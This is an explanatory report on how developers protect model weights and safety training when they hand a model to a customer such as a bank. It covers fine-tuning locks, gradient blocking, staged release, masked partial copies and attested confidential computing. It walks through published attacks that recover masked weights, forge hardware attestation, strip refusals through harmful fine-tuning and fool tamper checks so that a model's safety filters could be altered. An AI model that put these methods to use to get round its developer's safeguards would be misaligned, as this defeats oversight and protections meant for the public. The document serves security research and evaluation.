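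The recipient has to remove the lock only once. Suppose an ordinary fine-tuning job takes one unit of compute. Ten jobs on the locked model would take at least 64 units, while removing the lock and then doing ten jobs would take about 60. A bank that expected to adapt the model often would therefore use less compute if it removed the lock first. One recipient could also remove the lock and share the unlocked model with others, who would not have to repeat that step.

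A fiftyfold increase in a small amount of computation may still leave a small total. Removing the lock from this model took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which one processor running at a hypothetical 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in about five hours. But this was about a fifth of the computation needed to train a model of that size efficiently. If a similar ratio held for the largest models, most recipients would be unable to remove the lock, but Sakamoto and colleagues measured the ratio only at 600 million weights.

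The lock also affects honest users, because it makes training the model on a bank's fraud cases just as expensive as training it on harmful material. It can also make the model worse. Qwen3-8B scored 73.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before locking and 58.1 per cent afterwards. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the loss to too little training of the replacement chains and to a mismatch between their data and Qwen's. Models they had trained themselves lost much less on most tests, but these had scored near chance on MMLU before locking.

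Locking probably does little to protect refusals. When Sakamoto and colleagues trained locked models on harmful answers, reaching the best score took 17 to 39 times as long as with unlocked models. If removing refusals normally takes minutes, it would take hours with a locked model. They measured only how well the models predicted harmful text, not whether they wrote more of it. The lock is better suited to slowing extension, which requires longer training.

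### Protecting a small part of the model

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang et al., August 2026) describes a more selective method that leaves most of the weights open to training but adds a small protected component that should stop the model from learning from harmful examples.

In training, error signals called gradients pass backwards through the model and determine how the software adjusts each weight. The protected component sits after the last layer, where it can block these signals. To build it, the provider runs about 100 harmful examples through the model and records the list of numbers, *h*, that the last layer produces for each token. It then finds directions that these lists hardly use and constructs a table, *W*, that keeps only those directions. For each new example the component calculates

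*r* = size of *hW* ÷ size of *h*

and blocks the gradient if *r* is at or below a fixed threshold.

In a toy case, *h* has three numbers, and the third is zero for every harmful example. *W* then keeps the third number and sets the others to zero. A harmful example with *h* = (3, 4, 0) gives *r* = 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A safe example with *h* = (3, 0, 4) gives *r* = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and trains the model normally. A second part of the component reverses its effect on the model's answers, so they stay the same as before.

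Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the model's design and train the exposed weights in any way, but has only one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 100 harmful examples. They exclude attacks that remove, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. They did not test whether the provider could protect it in practice by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring calculations.

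The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers before and after harmful training. The last column gives the share of safe examples that the component lets through.

| Model and test set | Before | After, unprotected | After, protected | Safe examples let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
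| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because they mainly confirm that the component works as designed. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, Huang and colleagues attacked the model with the same 100 examples they had used to build the component. For BeaverTails, they set the threshold to cover all the harmful examples they had. If the component blocks every harmful example, the weights below it get no training signal from those examples, and the model can hardly become more harmful.

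An attacker with different examples might do better. Huang and colleagues found that when a few harmful examples fall outside the threshold, the protection usually survives small changes to the weights but can fail after large ones. A provider could raise the threshold to catch more, but on BeaverTails the component already blocked 21 to 31 per cent of safe examples. Collecting more harmful examples doesn't fully solve the problem either, because including more leaves fewer unused directions, and including enough makes the safe and harmful examples overlap.

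### How far to trust the tests

Both sets of results come from the defence's designers, who used models with at most 14 billion weights. Earlier defences looked strong in their designers' tests but failed when others tested them, sometimes after simple changes to the training settings. The new defences will probably also turn out weaker than reported.

The objection is weaker for the lock. Sakamoto and colleagues assumed an informed attacker, tried several attacks of their own and published their code. The burden of storing intermediate results comes from how training works, so a lucky choice of settings can't remove it entirely. But it is unclear from their measurements how well the lock would work on larger models. On Wikipedia text, larger locked Qwen3 models needed more extra training. On instruction-following data, with models the researchers had trained themselves, the extra training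 shrank with size, from 5.2 times as much text at 0.6 billion weights to 1.5 times at 8 billion.

*Gradient Immunity* is more vulnerable because its threat model leaves out what a capable recipient would probably try first. A bank with its own engineers and a rack of processors is not limited to one processor or to the exposed weights. The defence is better suited to stopping a careless or poorly equipped user.

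More than one group has found evidence for data filtering. The UK AI Security Institute cites work by Anthropic in which filtering also reduced harmful abilities and kept useful ones. The negative result on gpt-oss is a reason for caution, and attacks that need few resources are still possible on a filtered model. But filtering has the best evidence of the methods for leaving out one dangerous subject.

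### What remains unsolved

The UK AI Security Institute says no current method offers a hard guarantee of safety for open weights. Its researchers' best guess is that the two most important measures are filtering training data and auditing the model with full access, where testers fine-tune it to find the worst it can do. The institute wants more research on how harmful abilities emerge from training data and on fine-tuning methods that resist tampering.

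Casper and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether developers can build in enough tamper resistance to be a meaningful barrier to misuse. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken safeguards. Testers disagree on what to measure. Running 5,000 steps of fine-tuning may cost an attacker little, so a defence that withstands them may be weaker than it sounds.

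Developers also rarely publish such tests. In March 2026 the survey found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release tests of harmful fine-tuning. Thinking Machines has since reported such a test for its models Inkling and Inkling-Small.

### Releasing open weights in stages

Thinking Machines does not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard. Before publishing the Inkling models, it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and cybersecurity tasks, among others. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already provided. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

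This is a sensible way to decide because it assumes that some recipients will remove the refusals. But it depends heavily on what others have already published, and each new open model makes the next easier to justify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that, because the industry had no common standard, one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

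For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages:

1. A limited group can send requests to the hosted model.
2. The public can use it while the company monitors for misuse.
3. Users can fine-tune it on the company's servers.
4. Anyone can download the weights.

The company may also let vetted defenders fine-tune the model earlier, and it can stop at any stage. Hosted fine-tuning lets users supply their own data and training methods while the company keeps the weights, monitors their use of the model and can end their access. This is riskier than only answering requests, since users can train the model to misbehave, but less risky than publishing the weights. It would suit a bank that wants a customised model, provided the bank can send its training data to the company.

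Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence it would need to move a model from one stage to the next, or what would stop the move. It says it will publish criteria as it learns from Inkling and later models.

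## Partial copies that hold back or disguise some of the weights

A bank that cannot send its data out cannot use hosted fine-tuning, and a limited version gives it less than the full model. A partial copy is meant to give the bank the full model's answers in its own data centre. Secure hardware, sealed off from the bank's administrators, holds either the weights missing from the copy or the secret that reverses the disguise on the weights in it.

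### Why developers split a model

Running the whole model inside secure hardware would be simpler, but ordinary secure hardware is too small or too slow. Arm's TrustZone offers 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory and the first version of Intel's SGX about 128, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). Each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, has a table of weights that takes up 224 megabytes in the number format these systems use.

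Secure hardware in servers has gigabytes of memory and can hold a large model. But it runs on the central processor, which is slow at the multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. Saini and colleagues found that multiplying by that one table took over 70 milliseconds per layer, which adds up to more than two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. A graphics processor is far faster, but the machine's owner can read everything in an ordinary one.

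Splitting the model is a compromise in which the graphics processor does the heavy multiplication, while secure hardware does the lighter steps and stores the secrets. Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell processors can protect a whole model themselves, but many machines don't have them. Cryptographic methods that calculate on encrypted numbers would also protect the model in principle, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, put their computational overhead orders of magnitude above normal.

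### Holding back a few layers

The simplest split hides a few layers and leaves the others readable. *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, a 2025 position paper by Hanbo Huang and colleagues, calls for a design that lets organisations run a model locally while its developer keeps the weights secret. Saini and colleagues, who cite the paper, consider hiding a few layers a flawed way to do this because it protects only part of the model and makes poor use of the graphics processor.

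The bank can copy and fine-tune the readable layers from the first day. The hidden layers are exposed less directly, because the bank's machines calculate all their inputs and receive all their outputs. The bank can therefore collect as many input-output pairs as it likes and train a substitute on them. This is distillation of a small part of the model, and nobody outside the bank sees the requests. If the developer hides two of 32 layers, the substitute has to replace only about 6 per cent of the model's layers.

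Hiding only the last layer would be a particularly poor choice. Carlini and colleagues could not recover that layer exactly because they never saw the hidden states that go into it, but a recipient that runs all the earlier layers does see them. If the secure hardware returned a full list of scores, the recipient could work out the last layer of a model with a width of 4,096 from about 4,096 suitable answers.

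Hiding more layers makes a substitute harder to train but slows the model down. The developer could instead run the hidden layers on its own servers, where it could count requests. For every token, the bank would then have to send the developer numbers calculated from its customers' records, which the bank's rule probably forbids.

A developer can also hold back individual weights scattered through the model. NNSplitter, a scheme from 2023, alters about 0.002 per cent of the weights and stores their true values in secure hardware. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, that is about 30,000 numbers. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with this protection on simple classification tasks. The altered weights gave an average accuracy of 39.6 per cent. After repairing them, the researchers reached 90.5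 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent with the true weights.

In Shevlane's example, DialoGPT users found substitutes for the missing code, but this doesn't show whether missing weights are as easy to replace. A few scattered weights are nearly as easy to replace, at least when the attacker has a closely related model. In these tests, the developer had fine-tuned a public model, whose original weights were good approximations of the missing ones.

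### Mask, offload, restore

Most recent schemes disguise the weights instead of hiding them. Each layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, *X*, by a table of weights, *W*. The secure hardware needs the result, *XW*, but wants the graphics processor to do the work without seeing *W*. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Mask: it turns *W* into a disguised table, *O(W)*, and gives that to the graphics processor.
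2. Offload: the graphics processor calculates *X·O(W)*.
3. Restore: the secure hardware uses its secret to turn this result into *XW*.

Suppose *W* has two columns, (3, 4) and (2, −1), and *X* is (2, 1). The correct result is (10, 3), because 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 and 2×2 − 1×1 = 3. To disguise the table, the secure hardware doubles the first column to (6, 8), triples the second to (6, −3) and swaps them. The graphics processor multiplies *X* by the disguised columns and gets (9, 20). The secure hardware swaps these numbers back to (20, 9) and divides them by 2 and 3 to get (10, 3). The graphics processor does all the multiplication by weights, and the secure hardware reorders and divides two numbers to recover the result.

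Four common ways to disguise weights are shuffling columns, scaling columns, adding a sparse mask and adding a low-rank mask. A sparse mask changes a small number of entries. A low-rank mask changes every column, but all the changes are combinations of a few shared lists of numbers.

| Disguise | How the secure hardware undoes it | What stays visible | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling columns | Puts the results back in order | Every column, unchanged | TransLinkGuard |
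| Scaling columns | Divides each result by a secret number | The direction of every column | Soter, TSQP |
| Sparse mask | Subtracts the effect of the changed entries | Nearly all the entries | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask | Subtracts the effect of the shared lists | Whatever lies outside the few directions of those lists | LoRO |

A fully random mask, *R*, would hide the weights much better. The graphics processor would calculate *X(W + R)*, and the secure hardware would subtract *XR*. But *R* is as large as *W* and has no pattern that would shorten the calculation, so calculating *XR* takes as much work as calculating *XW*. For a table with 768 rows and 768 columns, that is 589,824 multiplications for each list of inputs, compared with 3,072 for a low-rank mask built from two shared lists. The designers therefore choose masks with a simple structure, which the attacks below exploit.

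### One weakness in seven schemes

In the example, the disguised column (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) but points in the same direction. Suppose the developer made its model by fine-tuning a public one, in which the same column is (3.1, 3.9). The cosine is the usual measure of whether two lists point the same way, and it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between (6, 8) and (3.1, 3.9) is about 0.9996, while for the other disguised column, (6, −3), it is only 0.21. Anyone with the public model can therefore tell which column is which, despite the shuffling and scaling. Real columns contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so chance matches are much rarer than in this example.

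Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes, presented by their designers as separate inventions, transform weights in ways that all reduce to the four disguises. Any combination of the four can be written as

*O(W)* = (*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* a low-rank mask, *D* the scaling and Π the shuffling. Combining them in a different order or using one several times produces nothing new. It also does not hide the directions of the columns well. Shuffling and scaling leave directions alone, a sparse mask touches too few entries to change them much, and a low-rank mask affects only a few of the hundreds of directions available.

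The researchers built an attack called Collapse that exploits this weakness. Their attacker owns the machine and records everything outside the secure hardware, but doesn't break into that hardware. The attacker also has the public model and a set of labelled examples no larger than 1 per cent of the original training data. The researchers tested the attack on ten combinations of model and task, with models of 86 million to 1.54 billion weights.

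| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The disguised weights as they stand | 40–41% |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse, one of five published schemes | 90.3–90.6% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse, all four disguises combined | 90.0% |
| The true weights | 91.1% |

The disguises make the weights useless to someone who only copies the file, since starting from the public model works better. They lowered an informed attacker's score by about one percentage point. The tasks were easy, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and Zhou and colleagues ran each combination only once. The results don't establish that an attacker could restore everything a frontier model can do, and 1 per cent of such a model's training data might be hard to get.

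Changing the secrets often, though normally good practice, can make the weights easier to recover. Each change gives the attacker another copy of the same weights under a different mask, and comparing copies helps separate the weights from the masks. Developers with many recipients may face the same problem. If two banks received differently disguised copies of one model and pooled them, they could compare them without waiting for the secrets to change.

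### The rise and fall of ArrowCloak

Before Collapse, *Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) had used the problem with directions to break five lightweight schemes with an attack called ArrowMatch. It also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret list of numbers to each column before shuffling. This changes the columns' directions, and ArrowMatch then did hardly better than an attacker without the weights.

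In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowCloak's weakness is that it adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to every column. For example, if the mask affects only the third number, the column (3, 4, 1) might become (3, 4, 21), and (2, −1, 2) might become (2, −1, −33). The large changes all lie along one direction, which makes that direction easy to spot across the whole table. Someone who ignores it is left with (3, 4) and (2, −1), which still match the public model. Shuffling the columns doesn't help, because it changes only their order.

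Liu and colleagues needed only the disguised weights and the public model. Across six pairs of models and tasks, they matched between 99.92 and 100 per cent of the columns correctly. Their rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals in 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of cases. For BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, the attack took less than 12 seconds. Larger models are probably no safer, because the analysis predicts that under certain conditions the shared direction becomes easier to find as the tables get wider.

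Wang and colleagues had supported ArrowCloak with tests and a mathematical argument. The argument linked it to learning with errors, the problem of solving equations whose results contain small random errors, which cryptographers believe to be very hard. To prove that ArrowCloak was similarly hard to undo, they would have had to show that anyone who could undo it could also solve learning with errors. According to Liu and colleagues, Wang's team only rewrote its own equation in a similar form, which doesn't show that the equation is as hard to solve.

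The rewritten equation had other faults. Rounding the weights to whole numbers introduced a factor that did not cancel, and the numbers were not random and independent in the way the hard problem requires. The designers had tested whether the differences between the public and fine-tuned weights followed a bell curve. All 73 protected tables in BERT-base passed, but the attack still matched every column.

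The natural repair is to use more than one shared list. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, with a task that has two possible answers:

| Shared lists in the mask | Columns matched | Same answer as the original | Work left to the secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

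The last column compares the work of removing the mask with the work of doing all the protected multiplication inside the secure hardware. With 512 lists, the model an attacker rebuilds is no better than guessing, but the secure hardware does as much arithmetic as it would without a graphics processor. With 256 lists, the secure hardware does half that arithmetic, and the attacker gets a partly functioning model. These figures are based on counts of operations, and actual running times would depend on the hardware.

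### Models without a public relative

A frontier developer could object that none of this applies to its models. Collapse, ArrowMatch and the attack on ArrowCloak all rely on a public model that the developer used to make the protected one. Anthropic has not published an earlier version of Mythos for the bank to compare with its disguised copy.

The objection is partly right, because without a public relative the bank could not match disguised columns to known ones, and Zhou and colleagues' final step would not work as they describe it. But their earlier steps, which work out the relative order of the columns and remove the low-rank mask, compare disguised versions only with each other, so a frontier model would still lose part of its disguise. A relative's weights could also become public later. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a leak of Sol's weights would give attackers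 something to compare with a disguised copy of the Cyber model.

Saini and colleagues had already broken one kind of protection in February 2026 without using any related model. They studied a system like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and keeps the order secret. At one point in each layer, the secure hardware rearranges the inputs to match the shuffled weights. It adds random noise to the inputs first, to hide the new order. When the graphics processor returns the result, the secure hardware subtracts the effect of the noise.

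Calculating that effect for fresh noise is slow. With LLaMA-3 8B and a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds. This fell to 3.6 seconds when the secure hardware prepared a small number of noise lists and their effects in advance (ten in the main tests), then mixed them in random proportions each time.

The mixtures look random but vary in only ten directions, while each list in this model has 14,336 numbers. For example, if the inputs are (5, 2, 7) and the noise is always a multiple of (1, 1, 0), the attacker might see (15, 12, 7) one time and (1, −2, 7) the next. In both cases the first number exceeds the second by 3 and the third is 7, as in the original. The noise never changes those two facts, however randomly the secure hardware chooses the multiple. Once an attacker has seen enough samples to know all ten directions, they can work out the secret order from the part of the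 signal that the noise doesn't change.

The attack failed completely below that number of samples and always succeeded above it. On a single processor thread, recovering the secret order for one layer took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B, 25 minutes for LLaMA-3 70B and 101 minutes for LLaMA-3.1 405B. At that rate, all 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours. Preparing more noise lists only made the attack take proportionately longer, and using a random selection of them each time only increased the number of samples needed.

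The attack depends on the shortcut, and Saini and colleagues tested it on a simulation of the protection, not on a product in use. Their attacker can also choose the inputs that reach the secure hardware, which a developer might try to prevent. Still, the result shows that the absence of a similar published model is not enough to keep a frontier model safe. The developer would have to use fresh noise and accept the delay, or find a different method.

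The recovered model matched the original's score of 82.34 per cent on school-level word problems and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Even a bank that did not want to leak anything would therefore have a commercial reason to remove the protection, after which it could run the model without the secure hardware.

The same shortcut undermines checks against tampering. Soter and TSQP add test inputs with known answers to the real ones, to catch a graphics processor that returns false results. Soter makes its test inputs by mixing ten prepared lists. Saini and colleagues were able to learn to recognise these mixtures, answer them correctly and alter the other calculations unnoticed. A recipient could use this to interfere with a model's safety filters, even without recovering the weights.

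### What a secure release should guarantee

Designers often argued that their schemes were secure because the obvious ways of undoing them failed. In June 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed stricter definitions of security, modelled on those in cryptography. Each describes a game between a developer, who trains a model and releases a protected version, and an attacker with limited computing power. The release is secure if no such attacker wins more than a negligible fraction of the time.

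- Weight recovery: the attacker gets the protected version and has to produce the original weights, within a small margin of error.
- Efficient inference: the attacker gets the protected version and an input, and has to produce the same answer with less computation than the protected version needs. This matters for schemes that deliberately slow down the released model.
- Indistinguishability: the attacker gets two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and the protected version of one of them. The attacker has to say which one it is.

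In the third game, an attacker who tosses a coin is right half the time, so the definition measures the improvement over that:

advantage = 2 × |probability of a correct guess − ½|

An attacker who is right 75 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.5. Scaling and shuffling columns fails this test badly. If one candidate has the column (3, 4) and the other has (4, 3), anyone can see that the first produced (6, 8), because it is (3, 4) doubled.

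Resistance to weight recovery is the weakest of the three guarantees. Yang and colleagues prove that indistinguishability implies it, because an attacker who can recover the weights can also tell which candidate they belong to. Efficient-inference security also implies it, provided that recovering the weights and running them takes much less computation than running the protected version. Resistance to weight recovery does not imply efficient-inference security, because a recipient may find a faster way to run the model without recovering its weights.

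The first definition would also miss much of what worries a developer. Collapse aims only for a surrogate model, so a scheme could resist weight recovery and still lose its commercial value. Zhou and colleagues use a more practical test, in which the attacker wins if the surrogate's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. Neither paper defines security against further training, although Yang and colleagues mention preventing modification as a goal. Even if the bank provably cannot read the weights, it might still be able to change the model's behaviour.

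Yang and colleagues applied their definitions to TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024 that needs no secure hardware. Its designers wanted to publish a version of a model that anyone could run, but up to eight times more slowly than the original, and to reserve a fast version for authorised users. They replaced certain weights with the terms of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a more complicated formula. Each term multiplies the same secret weight by a different function of a second secret number.

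This reveals too much, because dividing one term by another cancels the weight. In a simplified case, the weight is 3, the second secret is 2, and the developer publishes 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 2² = 12. Dividing 12 by 6 gives the second secret, 2, and dividing 6 by 2 gives the weight, 3. The real functions are more complicated, but a computer can solve them in much the same way.

In six models, Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76 and 100 per cent of the protected weights to within 1 per cent of their true values. The largest model, Llama-2 13B, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, at an estimated cost of 22 cents. TaylorMLP failed the weakest of the three definitions, so it could not meet the other two either.

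### Current repairs

Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that goes beyond the four disguises by making each exposed column a combination of two original columns, and doing the same to the rows. For example, if the secure hardware added twice (2, −1) to (3, 4), it would expose (7, 2), whose cosine similarity to the public model's column (3.1, 3.9) is only 0.81. Undoing the mixing still takes little computation because each column is mixed with only one other.

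The surrogates that Collapse produced against this repair had an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, about what an attacker can get from the public model alone. On one task, however, the surrogate for a Qwen model with 490 million weights reached 66.9 per cent, while the public model reached 51.2 per cent, so the disguised weights may still have helped. The researchers acknowledge that they did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they do not claim that their repair is secure in general. ArrowCloak had likewise looked strong against the attack it was designed to stop.

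An older scheme, GroupCover, also mixes weights and hides the columns better than most. Zhou and colleagues did not test it, but they point out that it groups columns by similarity before mixing them, so an attacker with the public model might be able to guess the groups. They object to ShadowNet because it reveals some information about its dense mask to the graphics processor to save time.

Even the disguises that need little computation are slow. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the new repair and 923 with ArrowCloak. The graphics processor accounted for about 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and the rest went to preparing, transferring and restoring the numbers. Better software than their Python prototype would reduce these delays, but a design meant to use a fast processor should not leave it idle most of the time.

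A developer can't repair a disguise once it has delivered the copy. Yang and colleagues note that switching to another scheme doesn't protect a model already released under a broken one, and a recipient can keep the old file until someone publishes an attack. This matters less for a model that will soon have open rivals. If open models catch up in four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute's measurements suggest, a disguise that survives for a year may protect the model for most of the time it needs protection. But the year or so between ArrowCloak's publication and its defeat is weak evidence of how long it would have held against a well-funded recipient who never published the attack. None of these disguises justifies delivering a copy of a model that the developer considers dangerous in the wrong hands.

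## Encrypted full copies that only approved hardware can open

The schemes in the previous section leave the bank with disguised numbers that it can study for as long as it likes. Strong encryption would keep the bank from learning anything useful this way, but a graphics processor can't run a model on weights encrypted in the ordinary way. With an encrypted full copy, secure hardware in the bank's own data centre first decrypts the weights, and the developer releases the key only to hardware and software it has approved.

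Banks already encrypt files in storage, so that a stolen disk is useless, and in transit, so that nobody can read them on the network. Neither protects a model's weights once a program loads them, because they are then readable in memory and an administrator can copy them. Encryption in use, or confidential computing, should prevent this. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to protected memory, holds the key internally and stops other software from reading that memory.

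Secure hardware of this kind now usually protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Whoever runs the physical server can start and stop the virtual machine but should not be able to see inside it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects single programs. Nvidia extends the protected area to its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors.

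### One delivery, step by step

*Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of steps for a company that runs its model on a rented cloud server it doesn't trust. In a delivery to the bank, the developer is in that company's position and the bank owns the server. Suppose the model takes up 405 gigabytes and the server has Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200s.

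1. *Encrypted file.* The developer encrypts the weights and sends them. The bank can copy the file freely, but it can't use any of the copies without the key.
2. *Hardware start-up.* The bank starts a protected virtual machine with software that both sides have agreed on. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
3. *Attestation.* The developer's key server, or broker, sends a random number that it will accept only once. The Intel processor signs a report containing that number, the software's fingerprint and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The graphics processors sign reports of their own.
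4. *The developer's check.* The broker verifies that the signatures trace back to Intel and Nvidia, that neither company has revoked them, that the fingerprint is on the approved list and that the report is fresh.
5. *Release of the key.* The broker encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so an administrator who intercepts the message can't open it.
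6. *Decryption.* The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics processors over an encrypted link. At about 10 gigabytes a second for each processor, this takes around five seconds if all eight load equal shares and the disks keep up.
7. *Answers out.* The bank's staff send requests to the virtual machine and receive answers. No customer record leaves the building.

The random number in the third step prevents the bank from reusing a report made before it changed the software. The fingerprint also helps the bank check that the approved software has no hidden way of sending records to the developer. In this sequence, the developer takes part each time the model starts, but not each time somebody asks it a question.

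### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without protection on a server like the bank's.

| Workload | Speed lost to protection |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one processor, well configured | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four processors (a model with 229 billion weights) | About 1.5% |
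| Answering requests on eight processors (same model) | About 3% |
| Answering requests with standard software or unfavourable settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight processors | 10–13% |

A protected processor calculates as fast as an ordinary one, but communicating with it takes longer. Sending it one instruction took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A test program that sent 181 instructions separately for each step of an answer took 2.6 milliseconds per step without protection and 6.4 with it. When the program bundled its instructions in advance, protection only slowed each step from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. The remaining delay comes from encrypting the traffic between graphics processors, so it is longer with eight processors than with four.

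Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that benefits from low figures, and they did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Even that is small compared with the slowdown from splitting a model between secure hardware and an ordinary graphics processor. A bank willing to buy new machines no longer has to accept a partial copy for the sake of speed.

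### What a bank can get today

Google has the most mature offer. In April 2025 it announced that customers would be able to run its Gemini models at their own sites through Google Distributed Cloud, on Nvidia Blackwell machines with confidential computing. That August it made the models generally available for sites with no internet connection. A broker on Google's servers can't check each start at such a site, so the system that does the checking has to be installed with the model. This arrangement therefore depends more on the hardware than the delivery described above does.

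Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), based on work with the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design for a service in which customers' data stay encrypted except inside machines that have passed attestation. The same method can protect model weights. Anthropic presented the design as research into running its own service and did not offer to deliver Claude to anyone's data centre.

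In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the exchange between the broker and the protected machine. It addresses the bank's case. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that most confidential AI products protect the customer from the model, whereas this one "protects the model from the customer".

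OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. If so, the protocol works on real chips, but those chips were in data centres run by cloud companies that were not trying to break into them. The more limited public demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program with a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but do not verify a graphics processor's signature. A developer would have to repeat the tests on the machine the bank plans to use.

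### Whether the encryption can fail

The weights stay secret from the bank that holds the encrypted copy only if every safeguard works. The cipher must be secure, the key broker must give keys only to genuine hardware, and that hardware must resist physical tampering by the bank. The approved software must never output the weights, and nobody at the developer or the chip maker may leak a key.

The cipher is the developer's smallest security concern. The standard choice, AES with a 256-bit key, has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

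The encryption that protects a server's memory is weaker, although it also uses AES. It produces the same encrypted result every time the same data is stored at the same place in memory. If one location only ever holds "yes" or "no", someone who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise them later without knowing the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness. Server chips use the weaker method so that they can protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

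An attacker probably couldn't read weights this way, because they vary so much that the dictionary would need an entry for nearly every possible combination. But a processor also handles its secret signing keys in memory, in small steps that each have few possible values, and recovering one such key can be enough to defeat attestation.

### Keys only for genuine hardware

The broker checks a signed report about the bank's server, not the server itself, so the check depends on the assumption that only genuine secure hardware could have produced the signature.

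AMD's chips derive their signing keys from a root secret built into each processor and from the version of the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The link between versions is a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate forwards and practically impossible to reverse:

secret for version *v* = *H*(secret for version *v* + 1)

A chip running firmware version 7 can calculate the secret for version 6 but not for version 8. Attackers who break into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign a report as if it came from newer, repaired firmware.

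This protection fails if someone obtains the root secret, from which all the others are derived. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including ones that AMD had released to fix known flaws. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a developer could accept only newer chips. The bank would then have to buy a new server, but the rest of the arrangement would stay the same.

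Newer attacks are harder to avoid. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. It lets whoever controls the server read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation. The same researchers had corrupted the chip's internal routing in an earlier attack. Both Mior and the attack on Milan assume a dishonest administrator with full control of the server's software. SEV-SNP is designed to keep such an administrator out, and in the bank's data centre the administrators work for the recipient.

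The broker can also receive a genuine report and still connect to the wrong machine. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a weakness in attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. After the client verifies a legitimate server, an attacker can divert the connection so that the client encrypts its data to a compromised server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

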